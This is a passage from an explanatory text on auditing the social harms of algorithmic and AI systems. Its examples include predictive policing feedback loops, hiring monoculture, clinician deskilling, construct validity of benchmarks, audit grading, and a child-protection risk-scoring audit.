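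In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime prediction software. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

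The algorithm was only reproducing an imbalance already in the records, so that result did not require a feedback loop. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The study depends on the 20 percent figure, which the researchers chose, and on a national survey fairly representing drug use in one city. It used no actual predictions from a police force, as The Markup (2021) points out, so it does not show what PredPol's customers did. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thereby concedes the problem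 with drug records but denies that its product uses them.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when such a loop runs away. It represents the police records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and the patrol goes to the district of that colour. The ball is then returned to the urn, along with another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. The district with more records therefore gets more patrols, but the other district still gets some.

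In this model, when two districts have equal crime, an early gap between them does not tend to widen, although the police never learn that the districts are alike. If the urn starts with 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, the first district's long-run share of patrols varies by chance, but it averages 60 percent and will usually be between 50 and 70 percent. The growth in the table comes from the rule of always patrolling the district with more records.

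If patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to another, the second district eventually gets practically all the patrols, although it has only 52 percent of the crime.

These results assume that every record comes from a patrol. Residents also report crimes, and Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. Their formula gives the district with the 11 percent rate about 54 percent of the patrols, close to its fair share, if reports and patrols' discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates. Feedback is therefore a greater danger for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for offences that victims usually report, such as car theft. But reports are not a complete safeguard, because people who distrust the police may not call them.

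As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding more of the incidents found in places that police patrol more often. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and police make 90 visits to one and 10 to the other, finding one incident each time. Discarding 90 percent of the first district's records and 10 percent of the second's leaves nine in each. In simulations, this filter brought forecasts close to the true shares of crime. It would not help the city in the table, because no filter can recover incidents in a district that police never visit. A lender faces a similar problem if its software learns only from approved applicants, since it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

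### Many employers, one model

Harm can also accumulate when many institutions use the same model. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who rejects applicants for an arbitrary reason, such as not wearing purple shoelaces, does not usually wrong them, because they can apply elsewhere. If one arbitrary rule governs much of a job market, however, it can shut the same person out of many opportunities without good reason. Ordinary fairness tests can miss this, because software may reject equal shares of men and women while rejecting the same individuals everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

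Employers can lose out too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that two firms can hire worse candidates by sharing an algorithm than by using their own recruiters, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In an invented example based on their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. When a recruiter or the algorithm doesn't rank the excellent candidate first, that candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

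| | Two independent recruiters | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ranking puts the excellent candidate first | 67% | 80% |
| Chance that either firm hires the excellent candidate | 92% | 90% |

Firms that share the algorithm hire its top two candidates, so they miss the excellent one whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 10 percent of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake, and both miss the excellent candidate only about 8 percent of the time. Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm, because its own chance of hiring the excellent candidate would fall from 45 to 41 percent.

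Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm with this effect always exists under two conditions. The firm that chooses second must do better with its own independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's equally accurate one, and it must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Not every algorithm has this effect. In the example, an algorithm that put the excellent candidate first more than about 83 percent of the time would do better than the two recruiters.

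*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first large body of evidence from real hiring. The study uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games that one vendor, pymetrics, designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The vendor's models then recommended some applicants to the employer. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendations.

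This was more than chance would produce. As a rough guide, if every position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8 percent, only about 2 in 10,000 would have been rejected all ten times. One likely reason is that pymetrics stores most of an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone at several companies. By contrast, in an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms, the rate of repeated rejection closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

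Some people may be rejected repeatedly because they are poor candidates. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by calculating how every applicant would have scored for every position, and found that each would have received at least one recommendation. That is an easy standard to meet with 1,746 positions. They also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, and they count the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because employers seldom consider such applicants further. Still, the simulation suggests a real burden, since applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

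The same records show how a vendor's overall figures can hide larger racial gaps in individual positions. The models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 90 percent, which is above the 80 percent guideline. Among individual positions, however, about one in ten fell below the guideline for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

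### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid uniformity by buying from different companies, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models often make the same mistakes. They measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer across thousands of multiple-choice questions.

| Set of answers | Models | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement |
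|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Competition to build the best model may therefore make errors more similar. An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), similarly found that improvements in deployed models mostly did not make their results less uniform.

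Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Twenty firms advertised the same job, each picked one of 20 language models at random, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen interviewees at random, and 75 percent if they had all used the same model. Random choice is not the ideal, however, since sensible employers will agree that some people are unsuited to a job.

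It is less clear whether uniformity harms applicants as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not firms share a model, because a firm that loses its favourite hires someone further down the list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it analyses. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms shared a model. The favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

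These arguments give good reason not to read a rate of repeated rejection as a rate of unemployment. But Kim and colleagues' measure of satisfaction leaves out applicants who found no job, and the number of jobless people can stay constant whether or not they are the same people each year. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 50 one-year jobs every year for five years. If all employers use one fixed ranking, the same 50 people will be out of work the whole time. If employers choose independently each year, 50 people will still be jobless at any time, but only about three will miss out all five times. Creel and Hellman's objection concerns the people who are always rejected, so showing that the total number of jobless people is unchanged does not answer it.

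### Workers' skill and dignity

The ripple effect trap concerns how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Over time, the tool can also change what people there are able to do.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists through their first year with AI software that drafts radiation treatment plans. A plan must deliver enough radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The study had 42 participants from a five-site North American hospital system: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers observed 52 working sessions in which staff explained their thinking aloud, and held 24 interviews and five workshops.

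The software was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15 percent faster, and the plans were slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's suggestion. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists reported that they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. The researchers asked a couple of them to produce a plan without the software, and the dosimetrists managed it but took longer than they used to.

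Staff did not expect to lose their jobs, but they feared having less to contribute, as "AI babysitters" or "bystanders in their own practice". In Rueda and colleagues' terms, this threatens the specialists' status dignity, which rested on hard-won skill. Losing that skill would also be a practical problem, because the oncologists still relied on their own judgement for patients with unusual anatomy, and a hospital that counts on staff to catch the software's errors needs people who can recognise a bad plan. The loss may compound, because someone who is out of practice has more reason to accept the software's next suggestion.

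The study shows how this decline can develop but not how large or common it is. Most of the evidence is self-reported. The researchers had no comparison group without the software and did not formally measure manual skill before it arrived. Ehsan and colleagues cite separate research in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the body with a camera, became worse at working without AI.

Some staff found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the software, and another ran a weekly contest to predict its output. The researchers also added a display showing which colleagues had changed or rejected earlier plans, and why. Participants said the display made them less inclined to approve suggestions automatically. These records included 23 violations of dose limits that the software had missed in a month, and one team used them to argue successfully against a staff cut.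 Ehsan and colleagues have since turned such practices into a general framework, but have evaluated it only in two workshops, where 17 people applied it to imagined scenarios.

### Three layers of evaluation

A test of the treatment plans would not have revealed that the planners were losing skill. Weidinger and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, divide evaluation into three layers according to how much of the surroundings it includes. *Capability* evaluation examines the AI system and its parts. *Human interaction* evaluation examines what happens to people who use the system or see its output. *Systemic impact* evaluation examines the institutions, economy, society or natural environment around it. Their main example is misinformation:

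| Layer | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system produce false statements? | Fact-checks of a sample of answers |
| Human interaction | Do people believe them? | An experiment that compares beliefs before and after reading |
| Systemic impact | Does public knowledge or trust suffer? | Surveys of trust over time, or counts of false AI-made content in circulation |

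A good or bad result at one layer need not carry over to the next. Few viewers will believe a fake video of a cat scuba diving, for example. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some content as fake can make people more willing to believe whatever has no label. So a company that labelled part of its output correctly could do well on a capability test and still leave the public worse informed. Trust might also fall without anyone believing a fake, if people began to dismiss genuine recordings as AI-made.

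The layers do not form a sequence, so researchers can work on all of them at once, but they had neglected the human interaction and systemic layers. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023 and found few at either layer.

Later research has studied the systemic layer in several ways. Bommasani and colleagues linked real decisions about the same person across companies, which no single employer could have done. Kim and colleagues used a simulation, which let them vary how many firms shared a model while holding everything else constant, but they had to assume how firms and applicants behave. Ehsan and colleagues studied one institution closely enough to notice an effect that its managers were not measuring. All three projects concern work, and auditors have far fewer measures for harm to culture or civic life.

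### How much of a change is due to AI?

Even when researchers can measure a change in society, they may not know how much of it AI caused. Suppose call centres worldwide employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak, which came just before companies began to adopt chatbots. Meanwhile, in one country whose call centres serve foreign companies, an industry association reports that its members are hiring.

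Both reports can be right. The association may count other outsourced office work as well as call centres. Companies may also have moved jobs there from richer countries, which would reduce employment in those countries and raise it there even if chatbots had no effect. Better websites, weaker sales or overhiring before the peak could also have reduced the global total.

The 5.3 percent figure compares employment with its peak, but the effect of AI is the difference between actual employment and what it would have been without AI. Employment figures alone don't show what it would have been. Suppose employment was 100 at the peak and is now 94.7. AI has reduced it by about 8 percent if it would otherwise have grown to 103, but by little more than 1 percent if it would have fallen to 96 anyway.

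A staged introduction could separate the job losses caused by a chatbot from those with other causes. A company with many call centres could randomly choose which get the chatbot this year and which get it next year, then compare the changes in staff numbers. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 workers, and after a year the centres with the chatbot have 900 and the others have 960. Because both groups went through the same year of sales and wages, the best estimate is that the chatbot caused 60 of the 100 job losses at the centres that had it, and other factors caused 40.

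The comparison fails if one group affects the other. If the company sends overflow calls from the centres with chatbots to the centres without them, the second group will keep more staff than it otherwise would have, and the chatbot will seem to have destroyed more jobs than it did. Assigning whole clients or product lines to the chatbot, and keeping their calls separate, would reduce this problem, but the experiment would still miss wider effects. A company whose costs fall may win customers from a rival, whose workers may then lose their jobs. Weidinger and colleagues warn that, for reasons like these, effects in a small trial can disappear once everyone adopts the technology.

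Researchers can study effects across a whole industry by looking for a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives some places a technology before others. Weidinger and colleagues mention one study that compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different access to ChatGPT. A study of call centres could compare employment in those serving languages that chatbots handled well early on with employment in those serving languages that chatbots handled badly until later. This works only if employment in the two groups would have followed similar paths without chatbots. Researchers can check whether it did so before chatbots arrived, but they cannot prove that it would have continued to.

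A study of harm should track what happens to individual workers as well as the number of jobs. Someone who loses a call centre job and finds office work for less pay has suffered an economic loss even if total employment stays the same.

Timing limits all these designs. By the time national statistics show a clear decline, most companies may already have adopted the technology, leaving too few without it for a comparison. A company that wants to know how its chatbot affects its workforce has to decide which employees get it first, and start keeping records, before launch.

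## Turning a harm category into an audit test

An *audit category* is a class of harm that an auditor commits to looking for, with its own tests and evidence. To turn "dignity violation" or "performance disparity" into an audit category, the auditor has to choose what to examine, how to measure it, and how bad a result must be before somebody changes the system.

### From a component to a harm

A benefits office might use an AI telephone assistant to transcribe what callers say and draft case notes from the transcripts. A caseworker would then check each note and use it to decide the claim. The safety-engineering chain from the courtroom example, which Rismani and colleagues use to connect tests with harms, also applies here. The auditor has to make a decision at each link.

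The *component* is the part of the system the auditor examines. Rismani and colleagues distinguish the input data, the model, the output, users' interaction with the output, and the full system. In the benefits office, the auditor could examine the speech recogniser, the draft notes, or the notes after a caseworker corrects them. Suppose the auditor starts with the recogniser.

For the *attribute*, the auditor chooses accuracy on the key facts in a claim, such as rent, savings and the number of children at home. For the *measure*, the auditor has people listen to 200 recorded calls from each of two accent groups and count how many of the five key facts in each call the recogniser got wrong. They find 10 errors in 1,000 facts for group A (1 percent) and 45 in 1,000 for group B (4.5 percent).

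The auditor can work out the *criterion* backwards from the harm. Suppose the office decides that no group should suffer more than one wrong payment per 500 calls. Caseworkers catch two of every three errors, and one in ten of the remaining errors changes a payment. One wrong payment then corresponds to 10 errors in the finished notes, and to 30 errors by the recogniser. Since 500 calls contain 2,500 key facts, the limit is

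30 / 2,500 = 1.2 percent

Group B's result is over the limit, which is a *hazard*. If the assumptions are right, its members will suffer nearly four wrong payments per 500 calls. This is a forecast of *harm*, and the auditor needs payment records to find out whether the harm happened.

The limit depends on the caseworkers as much as on the software. If a backlog leaves them time to catch only one error in three, the limit falls to 0.6 percent and the recogniser fails for group A too. The auditor should also check whether caseworkers catch errors equally often for both groups. Even at the original limit, group A's pass is uncertain, because 10 errors in 1,000 facts are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. The auditor would need more calls before telling the office that group A is safe.

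### Four categories in one benefits office

The other categories need different components and different kinds of evidence. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Dignity | Performance | Allocation | Downstream effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component and attribute | Draft notes: how they portray claimants | Recogniser: accuracy on key facts | Caseworkers' decisions: whether they are correct | Whole service: who still applies |
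| Test | Reviewers, including claimants, check 3,000 notes per group for a list of demeaning patterns | Listeners count wrong key facts in 200 calls per accent | Experienced staff decide 500 claims per group again, using the recordings | Analysts compare offices that get the assistant this year with offices that get it next year |
| Threshold | At most 1 demeaning note in 1,000 for any group | At most 1.2 percent of facts wrong for any group | Wrong refusals rise by at most 1 percentage point for any group | No group's applications fall by over 3 percentage points more than at the waiting offices |
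| Evidence from outside the model | Claimants' reactions to their own notes | Errors that caseworkers catch; repeated and abandoned calls | Payment records and appeal results | Interviews with people who stopped calling |
| Finding that would trigger a change | Notes often suggest, without evidence, that disabled callers exaggerate. The office stops drafting comments on character. | The recogniser gets 4.5 percent of facts wrong for one accent. Staff read key facts back to every caller. | Wrong refusals in one group rise from 4 to 7 percent. The office reopens those claims. | One community's applications fall by 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the waiting offices. The office restores a line that people answer. |

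For the dignity test, the auditor could adapt the patterns of language that Corvi and colleagues identified. Two of these, minimising a group's suffering and blaming people for their circumstances, are especially relevant to a benefits office. The reviewers would need the recordings as well as the notes, because "says she cannot climb stairs" may be neutral in the summary of one call and contemptuous in the summary of another.

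The limit of 1 note in 1,000 is stricter than some products need. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive content in 1 percent of outputs might be acceptable in a general-purpose assistant but could rule out a mental health support system. A benefits office is closer to the mental health case, since many callers are in difficulty and none can take their claim elsewhere.

The four tests also require different skills. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) makes similar distinctions within bias auditing. Unequal outcomes require statistics on demographic groups, demeaning portrayals require content analysis and consultation with communities, and slow changes require monitoring over time. An office that hired only a statistician would probably test performance well but dignity poorly.

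### What researchers have measured

Auditors can look for existing tests in the collection by Rismani and colleagues, who searched computing research for ways to measure whether an AI system follows any of eleven ethical principles. Most of the 791 measures they found assess the model or its output, and about 90 percent concern four principles: fairness, transparency, privacy and trust.

The researchers also matched each measure to one of the five types of harm:

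| Type of harm | Measures | Share of all measures | Share that assess users' interaction with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% | 49.4% |
| Social system | 205 | 25.9% | 33.2% |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% | 0% |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 6.7% | 9.4% |

The 6.7 percent figure for quality-of-service harm understates how many tests of unequal performance exist. Rismani and colleagues classified each measure by how its paper presented it, so they counted a gap in error rates as allocative if the paper was about loans or jobs. An auditor could also use many of those measures to test a speech recogniser.

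The gap in measures of social system harm is more serious. All 205 measures concern either information, such as whether users understand a system's explanations, or the environment, such as carbon emissions. None covers cultural, socio-economic or civic harm, so the benefits office could not use them to check whether a community had stopped applying. Apart from a few environmental studies, the papers also contain little about change over time, and none discusses how its measures could support long-term monitoring.

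Only 26.9 percent of the measures came with a stated criterion. Most of those criteria concern fairness and require some kind of equality between groups, which real systems seldom achieve, so practitioners fall back on rules of thumb such as the 80 percent guideline. Truong and colleagues found that three widely used measures of stereotyping also lack a limit for acceptable results. One counts words that mark a group as unusual, another compares how positive the text is about different groups, and the third scores words for emotions such as fear and joy, and nobody can convert a score on one into a score on another.

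Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. With the same gap in the benefits office, the auditor would know the recogniser's error rate but not how many errors caseworkers catch or how many uncaught errors change a payment. Without those two figures, the auditor could not have derived the 1.2 percent limit.

The main database search ended in August 2023, so the collection misses most work on today's generative systems. Some newer studies do trace errors to their downstream effects. The 2026 experiment on faulty subtitles linked a commercial service's mistakes to lower ratings of the speakers, but the ratings came from study participants and had no consequences for the speakers.

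### Does the test measure the harm?

A test can have a clear threshold and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into research on algorithmic fairness. The paper distinguishes a *construct*, something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, from its *operationalisation*, the procedure for measuring it. It argues that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the two. One of its examples is the hospital software that used medical costs to represent medical need.

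Another example comes from Britain's Universal Credit benefits system. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up the wages a claimant received during a month-long window that began when the person applied. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall into one window. The system would then treat the person as earning £2,000 a month and could deny them benefits. It had recorded every payment correctly, so an auditor who checked only the data would have found no error.

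Jacobs and Wallach point out that a simple check of *test-retest reliability* could have exposed the problem. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a measurement stays the same when the thing measured has not changed. The developers could have moved the start of the window and checked whether the claimant's calculated income changed. A window from 1 to 30 April, for instance, would have contained only one of the two payments.

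A reliable measurement can still be invalid, as the hospital's cost predictions were. Jacobs and Wallach therefore list seven aspects of construct validity. Applied to a count of demeaning sentences in the benefits office's notes, they lead to these questions:

| Aspect | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the counts look plausible to caseworkers and claimants? |
| Content validity | Does the list of patterns cover everything that "demeaning" means here, and nothing else? |
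| Convergent validity | Do the counts agree with another sound measure of demeaning text? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they differ from counts of text that is merely rude or negative? |
| Predictive validity | Do they help to predict related events, such as requests for a new caseworker? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what researchers already know, for example that demeaning text often leads to complaints? |
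| Consequential validity | What happens when the office starts to use the counts? |

The last question matters because even a good measure can be used in harmful ways. If the office used the test to delete demeaning sentences automatically, it might delete a claimant's account of the insults that drove her out of a job, which could be evidence for her claim.

### Defining a concept before measuring it

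Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend settling what a word means before deciding how to measure it. They describe four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by "demeaning". The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, which here could be a list of language patterns, the groups to consider, and a rule for adding up the results. The *measurement instruments* are tools that apply the definition, such as instructions for human reviewers or a program that detects the patterns. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

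Keeping the definition separate lets more people help write it. A claimant who cannot judge a text classifier can easily say whether a list of insults leaves something out. Wallach and colleagues mention one such omission from their own work in industry: calling disabled people "inspirational". When two reviewers disagree about a note, the separation also helps the auditor find out whether they understand "demeaning" differently or one of them misread the instructions.

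Researchers often skip this step. StereoSet, a widely used benchmark for stereotypes, pairs stereotypical sentences with sentences that contradict the stereotype. An unbiased model should prefer each kind half the time. Crowdworkers helped write the test items. Wallach and colleagues note that the definition of a stereotype was so high-level that the crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding, for example of whether a true generalisation counts.

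*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the results. One item, labelled as a test of racial stereotypes, begins with a speaker who likes Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelt. The model must then choose between two sentences about an exchange student, who stars either in art shows and plays or in the football team. Neither sentence relates to the salmon, Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and it is hard to see which answer would reveal a prejudice.

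Blodgett and colleagues found no faultless items among the sampled StereoSet items in which the model chooses the next sentence, and only 6 percent of the fill-in-the-blank items were faultless. Some of the faults were minor, but only about one item in ten passed even when the researchers ignored basic ones such as spelling mistakes. A model's StereoSet score is therefore weak evidence about whether it stereotypes anyone. In Winogender, a benchmark whose creators wrote the items themselves around occupations and pronouns, 58 percent of items had no faults, which suggests that a narrower concept may be easier to test well.

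But careful wording is not enough to make a benchmark valid. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. BBQ-accuracy is the share of correct answers on a set of questions about people from different social groups. Its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. One plausible explanation is that a model can get many of the questions right by reading the text carefully.

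This failure of discriminant validity matters in practice because companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they release a commercial model. A new model's higher score may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias. The comparison does not show which bias benchmark an auditor should use instead. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, and Desai and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks' creators understood the concept differently.

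### Can AI write the definitions?

Writing a good definition takes a lot of work, which is one reason researchers skip it. Defining *hate speech* alone requires reading the literature, consulting the people affected and deciding hundreds of borderline cases. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could produce a first draft of a definition.

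OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write definitions as sentence patterns with blanks. One pattern for hateful rhetoric was text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hateful expression] toward it. The definition lists what can fill each blank, such as religious groups for the target and slurs for the expression. A reviewer can use these lists as a checklist.

The researchers compared two ways of using the model. In the direct method, a single prompt described the task and the format. In the multi-agent method, several copies of the model reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts, and drafted and criticised the definition in turn. For comparison, they also converted a published definition of each concept into the same format by hand. The two concepts were hateful rhetoric and empathy in chatbots, and one expert for each scored all three definitions from 1 (worst) to 5.

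The more elaborate multi-agent method did not produce clearer definitions. For hateful rhetoric, all three definitions scored 1 for clarity. For empathy, the direct method's definition scored 4, the published one 2 and the multi-agent one 1. The multi-agent method did leave a record of its reasoning that people could inspect, though the experts rated it below the published work for how well they could trace its decisions and sources.

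The main weakness of the AI-written definitions was inconsistency. One defined target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then left some of these out of the options for filling the blank and added migration status, which was not on the list. Another mistake was a circular explanation of the category "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Such mistakes could spoil an audit. If a definition for the benefits office mentioned disability but gave reviewers no box to tick for it, the office might wrongly report that its notes never demeaned disabled people.

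These results come from a very small test. Both experts were co-authors of the paper, though they took no part in producing the definitions, and they could often tell which method had produced each one. Agarwal and colleagues also caution against concluding that AI did better than the published definitions, which other researchers wrote for different purposes and in a different format. They did not test whether the drafts led to better measurements or saved practitioners time. Each expert spent about 15 hours on the evaluation, so checking a draft may use up much of the time the model saves.

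Models newer than o3 may make fewer of these mistakes, but the problem of whose understanding the definition reflects would remain. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated panel is no substitute for real experts or affected communities. The benefits office could reasonably have a model draft the list of demeaning patterns and then ask claimants to find its faults. Using the draft without their review would lose one of the main advantages of writing a definition.

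### From test results to a grade

An audit of the telephone assistant would produce dozens of numbers, but the office's managers would probably want a single verdict. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe how Eticas, their auditing company, turns test results into grades. The auditor runs several tests for a risk and converts each result into a severity from 0 to 5, using bands fixed in advance. The highest severity determines a letter grade from A to E. A "pattern flag" (isolated, focal or systemic) records how widespread the problem is.

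Their published example concerns privacy. It uses existing benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how current models behave. The tests placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often it revealed them. Two of the three tests first gave the model examples of such disclosures.

| Examples shown first | Addresses revealed | Severity |
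|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. The flag is "systemic" because two of the three tests reached severity 3 or above.

The severity bands depend on the kind of failure. Severity 5 begins at 60 percent when the model reveals information a user entered, but at 30 percent when it reveals personal information memorised in training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider memorisation worse because users have at least some awareness of what they typed, a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from the percentages alone.

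### The worst result or the average?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade by the worst result because an average would hide what matters most to the company using the model. The three disclosure rates average 45 percent, but this figure does not show that the model was safe until someone gave it a single bad example. The researchers also measure each type of personal information separately, so that good protection of phone numbers cannot offset leaked addresses.

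Averaging also assumes that severity levels are evenly spaced. The severities 1, 4 and 5 average 3.3, but that number is meaningful only if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and severity levels usually give only an order. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by using only the order. It takes incidents from a public repository, in which people had recorded the kinds of harm involved, and calculates how strongly each kind is concentrated across the ranked severity levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated. A regulator could use such a ranking to decide which harms to tackle first, allowing for what incident repositories leave out, but the benefits office could not use it to judge whether its assistant was good enough.

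When an auditor grades a system by its worst result, the grade tends to fall as the auditor runs more tests. Suppose a sound system has a 5 percent chance of getting a severe result on any one test by bad luck. Over 20 independent tests, its chance of getting at least one severe result, and therefore a bad grade, is 64 percent. A company could then get a better grade by hiring a less thorough auditor. Auditors can reduce this problem by fixing the number of tests in advance and confirming any severe result on new data before counting it.

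Grading by the worst result can also hide progress. A developer who fixed nine of ten severe failures would still get an E, although the pattern flag might improve.

The better choice depends on who controls the conditions of the test. An attacker who wants email addresses will use whichever method works, so the worst result is a fair guide to the danger. Callers to the benefits office don't choose their accents to defeat its speech recogniser. The office needs the error rate for each group, which it can weight by how often the group's members call to estimate the total number of wrong payments. It also needs to consider the worst-served group's rate separately, because the total can be low even when that group's claims keep going wrong.

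Whichever method an auditor uses, the grade depends on the thresholds between bands, and outsiders can rarely check those that Eticas uses. The company, which sells audits, has published its thresholds only for the privacy example, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe as a first attempt at calibration. They say the company keeps the rest for its own practice. Their taxonomy does show where some tests are missing, because a way for a risk to arise that has no test yet appears as an empty slot.

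An auditor can justify keeping test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a system to pass. Keeping thresholds secret is harder to justify, because they depend on how much harm the auditor considers acceptable. If the benefits office received a B for allocation, a claimant it had wrongly refused could not tell whether the auditor had allowed for one such refusal in a thousand or one in twenty.

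## Audits of deployed systems and what the law requires

Claimants can question an auditor's thresholds only after someone publishes the audit. In March 2020 auditors delivered a report on a government system that scores children for risk, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) summarised the findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* without naming the country.

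### A child protection alert system

The system covers 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. It scores each child using 280 variables from seven administrative sources, such as education and criminal records. Every month it gives childhood offices in pilot municipalities a list of children to prioritise, with suggested alerts for the top 5 percent. The auditors worked for the responsible ministry, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system, and got broad access to its data under a confidentiality agreement.

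Officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. This target was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to a violation of a child's rights. Many children suffer severe abuse without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. As with the hospital software that predicted costs, the target reflected what the institution had done, so the tool favoured children who resembled earlier cases.

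The developers' headline figure was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This means that if someone picks one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94 percent of the time. It does not mean that 94 percent of alerts are right. At the threshold that triggers alerts, the model detected 73 percent of the children who were separated. About 3 children in 1,000 were, so for every 100,000 children the results would look roughly like this:

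| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about one alert in 23 would concern a child who was later separated, although some of the other children may need help too. The model is far better than chance, since 5,000 random alerts would find about 15 of the 300 children who were later separated. But a caseworker who has heard that it is "94 percent accurate" might overlook the 81 of those children who would not trigger an alert. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give sound advice that caseworkers should be told the detection rate instead. They also say that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94, but strictly, that metric does not depend on how common the event is.

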